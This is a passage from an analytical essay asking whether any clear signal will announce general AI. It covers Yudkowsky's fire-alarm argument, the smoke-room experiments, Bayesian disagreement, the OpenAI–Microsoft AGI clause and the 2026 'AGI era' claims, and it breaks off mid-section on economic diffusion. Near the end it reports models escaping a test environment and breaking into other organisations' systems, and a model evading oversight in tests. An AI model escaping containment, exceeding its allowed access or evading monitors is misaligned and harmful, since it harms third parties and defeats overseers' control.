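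Yudkowsky's next premise is that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Three people can each see smoke without having common knowledge of it, because none can be sure what the others have seen or what they think it is. When a bell rings, they all know that it is acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky points out that people readily leave when they hear a bell, although he considers a bell weaker evidence of fire than smoke. He can't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. If doubt about the fire were what kept people from leaving when they saw smoke, they should hesitate even more when they hear a bell.

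The last premise is that every sign of general AI will be open to argument. Nobody knows in advance which tasks require general intelligence and which have shortcuts. AI will tend to manage the tasks with shortcuts first, so each success is partly evidence that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the win mostly showed that a computer can play superb chess with methods that are little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's success at Go was stronger evidence, because its methods were more general. But AI is being developed for the first time, so there are no past cases to show how long after a Go champion general AI arrives.

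Yudkowsky also considered what leading researchers had said would convince them that general AI was near. Some would believe it when a machine seemed intelligent to them in conversation. He replied that such a machine would already be general AI, so the sign would come too late.

He concluded that no sign short of a working general AI will convince everyone, and that anyone who waits for such a sign before preparing will wait too long. He asked people who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that they give general AI a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and thinks it right to prepare. If acting would then feel much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date is holding them back.

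### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence about embarrassment is a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had male students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, supposedly before an interview about city life. After a few minutes, smoke began to come through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through one-way glass and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of first noticing it. By then, the smoke made it hard to see across the room.

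Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors who had been told to glance at the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. The rest sat in groups of three, and none of them knew what was going on.

| People in the room | Number of sessions | Sessions in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

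The groups of three students are the most revealing, because nobody in them had inside knowledge. A student who saw two actors ignore the smoke had some reason to think it harmless, so not reporting it could have been fairly sensible. If each student in the groups of three had behaved like the students who were alone, the chance that none of them would report the smoke would have been 0.25³, or less than 2%, so somebody should have reported it in about 98% of the groups. Somebody did in only three of the eight groups, and only one of the 24 students did so within the first four minutes. Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

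Afterwards, the students who had stayed put said they had decided that there was no fire, not that they had been frightened and embarrassed. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little attention to the others in the room. Latane and Darley therefore preferred a slightly different explanation from Yudkowsky's. They thought that other people's calm changes what the smoke seems to be.

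The difference matters for AI. If researchers are hiding their worries, they may speak up as soon as someone makes it respectable. But if their colleagues' calm has convinced them that there is nothing to worry about, making it respectable won't help, because they have no worries to voice.

Another standard explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will act first and bear the burden. Yudkowsky discussed it in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*. The same two psychologists had found good evidence for it in an experiment where students heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. On average, students who thought they were the only listener reacted more than three times as fast as those who thought others were listening too. The listeners couldn't see one another, so fear of looking foolish can't easily explain the delay. An AI researcher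 who assumes that governments or safety teams are dealing with the problem may be in much the same position.

Later research confirms that the presence of others holds people back, but more in some situations than in others. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined studies from the 1960s to 2010 with more than 7,700 participants. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise them as real more quickly, and weaker among people who knew one another. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on fires, reports that in cinema studies, people who stayed in their seats could keep others from leaving. It also cites a study in which experts relied less than untrained people on what others did.

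When each person is less likely to act, the chance that anyone will act doesn't always fall. Security cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded 219 public arguments and assaults, and at least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten of them. Help was more likely when more people were present.

The danger from general AI is ambiguous, so it resembles the smoke more than a street fight. But the students were strangers with six minutes to decide, whereas AI researchers have argued with one another for years. The experiment is good evidence that a group can fail to respond to a warning sign, but much weaker evidence that a whole profession will do so indefinitely.

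### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) argues that real fire alarms free people from embarrassment much less than Yudkowsky's argument requires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm was also ringing, and people who sat with passive actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where witnesses recalled customers who wanted to finish their meals.

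This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers never wrote up the rerun. But it raises a problem for the idea of common knowledge. Anyone who has seen people ignore an alarm knows that others may ignore the next one, so hearing it can't make everyone certain that everyone agrees it is time to go.

Grace thinks alarms help in several other ways:

- They wake people up, or warn them of a fire they haven't noticed.
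- They provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's own judgement, so a cautious person can point to the alarm instead of admitting to a hunch.
- They have authority behind them. Students leave a dormitory because the university will make trouble if they don't.
- They make a horrible noise, which gives even the calmest person a reason to go outside.

Practice probably helps too, since schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. Most of these mechanisms can work gradually, and for some people before others. A few of them already exist for AI. For example, instead of saying that AI feels frightening, someone worried about it can cite a survey by Grace and others in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

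She also thinks people usually respond to danger without any alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and the group's worry grows or fades depending on what they find. Whoever leaves first risks looking silly but makes it easier for the next person to leave. In a large society, those who have left may form a camp and no longer care if the other camp laughs at them. That would explain why the world is full of loudly expressed fears, some based on very little evidence, which nobody would predict from the smoke experiment alone.

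None of the dangers she reviews had a single moment that convinced everyone. Concern about the ozone layer grew among a small group of scientists before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed it in 1976 and bans followed. A few biologists worried about recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), and others opposed them until the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions. People still disagree about climate change and Covid-19. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which revealed nuclear weapons to the whole world at once, didn't make clear what anyone should do next, and Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

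Grace isn't sure that fear is the right thing to focus on, because people also find it hard to wear a cape in public, dance before anyone else does, or correct a professor's equation in front of a class. She calls someone "groupstruck" if other people's attention holds them back in any way. This pressure can discourage caution, but it can also encourage it, as when someone feels awkward without a mask because everyone else in the room is wearing one. So if worry about AI became normal in some circle, the same pressure would make it awkward to be relaxed.

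She therefore suggests talking in pairs or small groups, where people find it easier to admit concern than in a full auditorium. Someone has to be willing to speak first, and the others should respond with curiosity instead of laughter. Organisations can write cautious rules well before an emergency, when nobody will look frightened for proposing them, and can appoint someone like a fire warden with the authority to stop a project. People can also decide in advance what would change their minds, so that they notice if their standards slip.

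Grace also points out that people invented fire alarms and decided beforehand what everyone should do when they ring. Yudkowsky was looking for a development in AI that would be unmistakable on its own, whereas she suggests choosing a measurable sign, getting respected institutions to endorse it, and attaching a specific precaution to it. People would then have to agree on what to do, but not on exactly what the sign proves. Even that agreement may be hard to reach for general AI. Nearly everyone knows what a fire is and that they should leave, but people who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about whether to hold a meeting or shut down the data centres.

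### The test of Covid-19

Yudkowsky could accept almost all of this. If alarms are rare, that may simply be bad news, because Grace has not shown that people cope well without them. There are few examples of people coordinating long before a danger becomes obvious, and in the largest recent case they did badly.

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency, the highest formal alarm it had. It knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. Many governments in Europe and the Americas took few strong measures until March. By 11 March, when the organisation began calling the outbreak a pandemic, it had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Britain locked down on 23 March. Its public inquiry later cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave.

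The January declaration supports the point that an alarm may not prompt people to act. Concern then grew through evidence and argument, much as Grace describes, but this took weeks while infections were doubling every few days. Taiwan did better. It had set up a command centre and procedures after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Because it had decided in advance what to do, it acted on ambiguous evidence and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

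The responses to ozone damage and recombinant DNA are more encouraging. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage ozone, in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research before any accident had happened. But aerosol makers had cheap substitutes, and only a small community of scientists was doing the risky experiments. AI developers would lose far more money by stopping, and each has rivals who might carry on.

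Grace herself expects that people will probably agree too late that they should act on AI. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about the remedy than about the likely outcome. He wants individuals to stop waiting for agreement, while she wants to make agreement come sooner. She also warns that the lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to think there is a fire.

### How one event can push people apart

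Two people who reason perfectly and speak freely can disagree more after seeing the same event, so the premise that every sign will be arguable doesn't depend on embarrassment.

Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 10% chance that general AI is near, which means odds of 1 to 9. Then an AI system proves a famous conjecture. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

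likelihood ratio = (chance of the event if general AI is near) / (chance of the event if it is not)

Ana thinks such a proof had a 50% chance of happening if general AI is near and a 10% chance if it isn't, so her ratio is 5. Her odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%. Ben thinks computers would manage such proofs sooner or later anyway, so he puts the chances at 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. His odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

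Their estimates were identical before the proof and are now 24 percentage points apart, though neither made an arithmetic error. The table shows how their estimates change if they see more events of the same kind and treat each as separate evidence.

| Events seen | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| 2 | 74% | 14% | 60 |
| 3 | 93% | 16% | 77 |
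| 10 | over 99% | 41% | 59 |
| 25 | over 99% | 91% | 9 |

The evidence does eventually convince Ben, which supports the idea that concern can build gradually. But he needs 25 events to pass 90%, while Ana needs three. If general AI arrives after the fifth event, Ben will have had no warning, even though he was reasonable throughout. In practice he would need more than 25, because several proofs by the same model are not independent evidence.

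A single event could work as an alarm only if almost everyone thought it was far more likely to happen if general AI was near than if it wasn't. Suppose Ana and Ben each see a 10% chance that general AI is near. If both consider the event 100 times as likely when general AI is near, seeing it would raise their estimates to 92%. Ben would have to consider the event nearly impossible unless general AI was near, and Ana would have to know that he did. Otherwise, she might still take his silence for disagreement.

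### Three candidates since 2017

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Experts learned fairly little from it about what AI could do, because developers had already been using similar models for months. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that its techniques were not particularly innovative. The public learned much more. Tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT within a few months and knew that others had too. This created common knowledge, but only that a computer could now hold a fluent conversation.

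Some experts also changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but when he left Google in May 2023 he said he no longer believed that. In surveys after the release, AI researchers forecast much earlier dates than they had before. Rival companies responded quickly by building their own chatbots.

Yudkowsky thought that AI would seem intelligent in conversation only once general AI had arrived. He was wrong about that, because many people found ChatGPT intelligent in conversation, and by most definitions it wasn't general AI. But he correctly predicted that sceptics would move on to other things that AI couldn't do.

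On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement contained no new evidence about AI, but it offered the kind of social change that Grace had thought more promising than any technical result. She considered a warning from Stephen Hawking more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was.

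The statement mostly helped people who needed someone respectable to cite, such as a minister or journalist who wanted to raise the subject without seeming eccentric. Eight days later the British government announced a summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement wasn't the only cause, because the prime minister had already met the heads of the three companies that month. It also didn't persuade critics such as Narayanan, who thought that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to pose such risks and that talk of them distracted from present harms.

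The sentence was incomplete as a warning because it gave no indication of when general AI might arrive and included no specific request for action. The companies whose leaders signed it went on building more powerful models.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in the theory of quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding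 Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

These results changed what mathematicians can expect from AI. Because other people can check them, it is hard to make the usual complaint that a company has exaggerated. It is also harder to dismiss them as brute force, as people did with Deep Blue. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

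Even so, people who accept all the proofs can disagree about general AI as Ana and Ben do. Someone who thinks that original mathematics draws on the same reasoning as most other intellectual work will give the proofs a high likelihood ratio. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI is improving quickly but describes a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Proofs are among the most verifiable kinds of work, so on this view we should expect AI to produce great mathematics whether or not it is close to doing everything else.

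Proofs written by an AI system are hard to dispute because people can check them, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of how well the system does work that nobody can check. Running a government department well for a year would be much better evidence of general ability, but people would argue about whether the system had done the job well.

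## Who could announce general AI, and would the announcement settle the matter?

People often settle arguments by letting someone with authority decide, such as a court or an examiner. Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which someone would have had to decide whether general AI existed, and a lot of money depended on the answer. The companies rewrote the rules for that decision several times, then dropped the requirement.

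### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want an investor to own general AI, so it offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the wording from then on and points out that OpenAI's published definition of AGI was the broad one in its charter, while a contract needs something more concrete.

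In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had said the six members of its non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft would have no licence for any such system. The lawyer Suzy Fulton explained that the board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, and that most of its members were supposed to hold no shares in the company. Anthony Casey of the University of Chicago Law School saw no legal obstacle to the arrangement, but thought it could lead to a "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the mission. A few days later the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Within a week he had the job back, but he and four of the other five directors had lost their board seats, so a ruling on AGI could have depended on when the board made it.

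The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI. Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI therefore couldn't cut Microsoft off before having the means to pay it in full. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. But the test was less objective than it looks, because it required only the ability to generate $100 billion, and someone might still have had to forecast what a system would earn.

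By then the clause was also making it harder to raise money. OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost at least $100 billion, and few backers would pay for technology they might lose once it succeeded. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause. Altman said that if the company had known how much capital it would need, it "would have picked a different structure".

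On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI therefore no longer has the final decision. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler thought this was an improvement because OpenAI's board had had a huge conflict of interest, but he asked who was on the panel and how its members would define something that nobody else could. The announcement did not include the members' names or a definition of AGI.

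The companies also reduced the effect of a verdict. Microsoft, which now held about 27% of OpenAI, would keep its licence for models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI before then. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares rose on the news, but the deal had too many parts for the rise to show what investors thought about AGI.

A verdict that general AI had arrived would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, for example, ending the arrangement a year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same. The panel would have had to apply a disputed concept when each company stood to gain or lose billions of dollars from its decision.

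On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their agreement still stood, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not give the definition.

Two months later the companies stopped relying on a verdict. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't contain the term AGI.

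| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not in the announcement |

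This history doesn't prove that a workable definition is impossible. OpenAI had outgrown a deal that tied it closely to one cloud company, and would probably have wanted new terms even if everyone had agreed on what AGI was. The panel also never had a real case to decide, because OpenAI didn't declare AGI in the six months before the April deal. But the companies could have kept the panel and changed everything else. They had good lawyers, private access to the technology and seven years to find a test they trusted, but they preferred to use a fixed date.

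### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026 and released it the next day, four months after the new terms. Brockman suggested that people might one day look back and decide that AGI had arrived at about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said, as reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), he adds "I think we're there", but leaves readers to decide whether Astra qualifies.

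When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied, without saying yes, that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from a report in The New Stack.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and he admitted that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

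The interviewer proposed a stricter standard, under which AGI would have to keep learning after its training ended. Brockman thought it mattered little whether a model stores memories in its own network or in a file, as long as it learns from people and adapts to their needs. *A Definition of AGI* rated long-term memory as GPT-5's weakest ability, so someone who counts written notes as memory will find it much easier to agree with Brockman.

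On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". A commentary in Huxiu points out that he had first mentioned that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and that he then added that 400,000 more were on the way. The commentary counts Elon Musk as a third person to announce AGI that week, but Musk had forecast that AI would be able to do all purely digital work by the end of 2027.

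Altman was less enthusiastic about the term than either of them. He had recently said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Brockman's words did not affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, because those now ran to a fixed date. Before 27 April, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. Any market reaction to the claim is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares and investors in Microsoft or Nvidia were responding to a powerful new product as well as to a claim about AGI.

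Government rules didn't depend on the claim either. Brockman told reporters that the American government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin notes that this review is voluntary and that the framework expressly rules out any power to require approval before release. Officials did act after a particular incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve the evidence. OpenAI had itself delayed Astra for extra safety tests because of what the model could do in cyberattacks, not because anyone thought it was AGI.

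### Why many experts were not persuaded

Brockman had cited Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness), but ARC Prize itself did not claim that Astra was AGI.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, complained on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's paper of 1950. They include:

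- the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it
- the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen
- the Robot Student Test, in which a machine has to take university courses and earn a degree
- the Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for a living

For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence, and that there is no generally accepted test of AGI. The comparison shows how much evidence is missing, but it can't settle whether Astra is AGI, because an admirer can judge it on mathematics and a sceptic on making coffee, which a model without a body can't do.

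Gary Marcus at least had a standard set in advance. He and Miles Brundage had agreed on ten tasks and would check at the end of 2027 whether AI could do at least eight. One task is to turn mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Astra did this for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the task requires it for arbitrary proofs. Other tasks include following a new film and writing legal briefs without inventing cases.

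Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight, and hardly any human would pass. This supports Forrester's complaint that the list partly tests for superintelligence, but it doesn't justify Brockman's claim, because nobody has shown that Astra can do the seven easier tasks reliably.

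Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and thinks that probably no single test can measure general intelligence. His prediction about eight-year-olds is easy to check. A few such failures would show that Astra isn't AGI if the definition requires matching people at everything, but they would hardly matter if AGI only has to outperform people at most paid work.

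Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. She argued that the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" contains a judgement about what society should reward, and leaves out care, responsibility and democratic reasoning. She also asked which humans, tasks and tools OpenAI means by its other phrase, "generally smarter than humans". She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the claim. Her argument is a good reason to reject Brockman's confidence, but by the same reasoning nobody could show that Astra *isn't* AGI.

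Siegler complained that headlines would repeat the phrase about an AGI era as if the world were about to change overnight. When it didn't, he wrote, the public's disappointment would overshadow real progress and feed the growing backlash against AI.

### Who gains by declaring early, late or never

OpenAI had a good reason to make a bold claim in September. The Financial Times put its value at $852 billion ahead of a planned stock market listing, and cheaper Chinese models were threatening such valuations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* accepts that Astra's results were real, but describes Brockman as an interested party who made his statement when it was worth money. Huang also has a financial interest, because he sells the processors that such models need.

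A claim to have built AGI is weaker evidence when it comes from someone with an interest in the answer, though it may still be true. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing AGI if it has built it, and a 60% chance if it has only built something impressive. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. Someone who previously thought there was a 10% chance that the company had built AGI should raise that to about 14%.

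An admission from someone who stood to lose by it would be much stronger evidence. Under the October 2025 terms, a verdict of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. If Microsoft had a 50% chance of conceding that AGI had arrived when it had, and only a 5% chance when it hadn't, a concession should have raised the same listener's confidence that it had arrived from 10% to about 53%. Since April no contract has given Microsoft such a strong reason to resist, so even its agreement would now be weaker evidence.

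A developer may also have reasons to delay an announcement. A formal declaration would invite closer scrutiny from regulators and show rivals that the goal is within reach. OpenAI has promised that AGI will benefit all of humanity, so a declaration could lead people to ask when the benefits will arrive. Before 2025, declaring AGI could also have started a dispute with the investor paying for most of OpenAI's computing power.

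Some companies may never announce general AI, because they can move on to another goal. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they intend to define what this means when they get there, rather than seek a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had earlier dismissed the idea of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached an AGI milestone.

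Brockman's phrasing gave OpenAI much of the benefit of declaring that AGI had arrived, with little of the risk. "AGI era" made a good headline, but no later result could easily prove him wrong, because he offered it as a personal view, named no test and allowed for three different models.

### Whose verdict would count

A verdict on whether general AI had arrived would settle the matter only for people who had agreed to accept it. The panel of October 2025 would have decided which of the two companies owed the other money, but everyone else could have ignored its decision. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy made a more basic objection in 2023, that arguing over who should sit on OpenAI's board gave credibility to the claim that AGI was possible at all.

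Scientific societies can sometimes settle the meaning of a word. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks changed, although only a few hundred of its thousands of members voted and some astronomers still object. But astronomers agreed on Pluto's size and orbit, and they already accepted the union's authority over names. AI researchers disagree about both what Astra can do and what to call it. No single society speaks for them, and the AGI Society didn't attempt a ruling.

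American economists have a better model for deciding when a vague threshold has been crossed. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end, using several measures and no fixed formula. Most people accept its dates because the members are experts with little to gain from the answer. But the committee is slow, and it announced only on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

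A similar committee could probably put a rough date on general AI once its effects were clear. Brockman also expects people to identify the moment in hindsight, a couple of years later. That would be good enough for historians, but a year's delay is too long for people who need to prepare.

Governments, unlike committees and societies, can force a company to allow inspections, and they can write a definition into law that courts will apply even if researchers dislike it. But a government whose economic plans depend on its own country's AI companies isn't neutral. It might want to announce a national success early, or hide one from a rival state.

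### Models that outsiders cannot see

None of these bodies can judge a model it doesn't know about. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022, and Brockman told Stratechery that its importance was obvious to staff from their first conversation with it. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, running the older GPT-3.5, which looked so bad to people inside the company that they had trouble imagining anyone would want it. Until GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people outside the company argued about what ChatGPT meant for the future of AI without knowing how good GPT-4 was.

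A delay like that hides more progress now, because at METR's latest rate the best models' time horizon roughly triples in six months.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

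If the companies did this, the public would lose its usual sign of progress. General AI could be speeding up research inside a laboratory while the public judged the state of AI from a much weaker product. That product may also be a restricted version of a stronger one. The launched version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code to show that a weakness can be exploited, though OpenAI believes the underlying model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems.

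Employees can see more than outsiders, but not everything. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems. The earliest was about five months old. As The Next Web observes, the number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

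Outside evaluators began to get better access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR and three other groups. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

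The arrangement has already produced findings that a company might not have volunteered. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and said that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said this could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The evidence that would best show whether a laboratory was close to general AI may also be the most useful to its competitors, so laboratories are likely to redact what outsiders most need to see.

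Evaluators have access to models because the companies invited them, and current law gives governments little power to evaluate models without an invitation. The American review that Brockman mentioned is voluntary, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework behind it. Constantin explains that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own researchers, the Commission might never gain the power to evaluate it.

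## Would the economy or financial markets show it?

If general AI changed how most people work, figures for output and employment would eventually show it, whatever companies had announced or kept secret, but this might take decades. Market prices might move sooner because investors try to anticipate such changes.

### Why effects lag behind ability

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast general AI with the atomic bomb, which had its effect almost at once. Japan announced its surrender within a month of the first test in July 1945, and nobody had to retrain a workforce or redesign an industry first.

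Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect general AI to affect the economy slowly because its effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. Each industry has to find its own uses for AI, and people do most of that work at their own pace. AI Snake Oil notes, for example, that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 was good at searching the web and comparing products, yet nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task most people find trivial. They think o3 worked best where mistakes had minor consequences, whereas booking the wrong flight is expensive.

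They also argue that the slowest sector limits long-run growth. Suppose, for example, that AI takes over a fifth of all work at no cost, the people who did that work move to the other four fifths, and the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output can then rise by 25%, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. Spread over five years, that would add about 4.6 percentage points to annual growth, which everyone would notice, but over 25 years it would add 0.9 points, which many people would miss.

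The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case of slow diffusion in a 1990 article comparing the computer with the dynamo. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until around 1920.

Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The motor still turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, often in a building several storeys high. The big gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But owners whose old factories still worked had little reason to rebuild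 them. Productivity in manufacturing surged in the 1920s, about forty years after Pearl Street opened.

David was responding to the economist Robert Solow, who had joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, after firms had been buying computers for decades.

Reorganisation can even make productivity look worse at first. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) discusses this "productivity J-curve", an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. Its measured output falls by about 5%, and the gains show up only later, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as an investment.

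### AI that does the work of adoption

Most of the delay in electrification came from people having to redesign factories. General AI could in principle do much of the work needed to adopt it.

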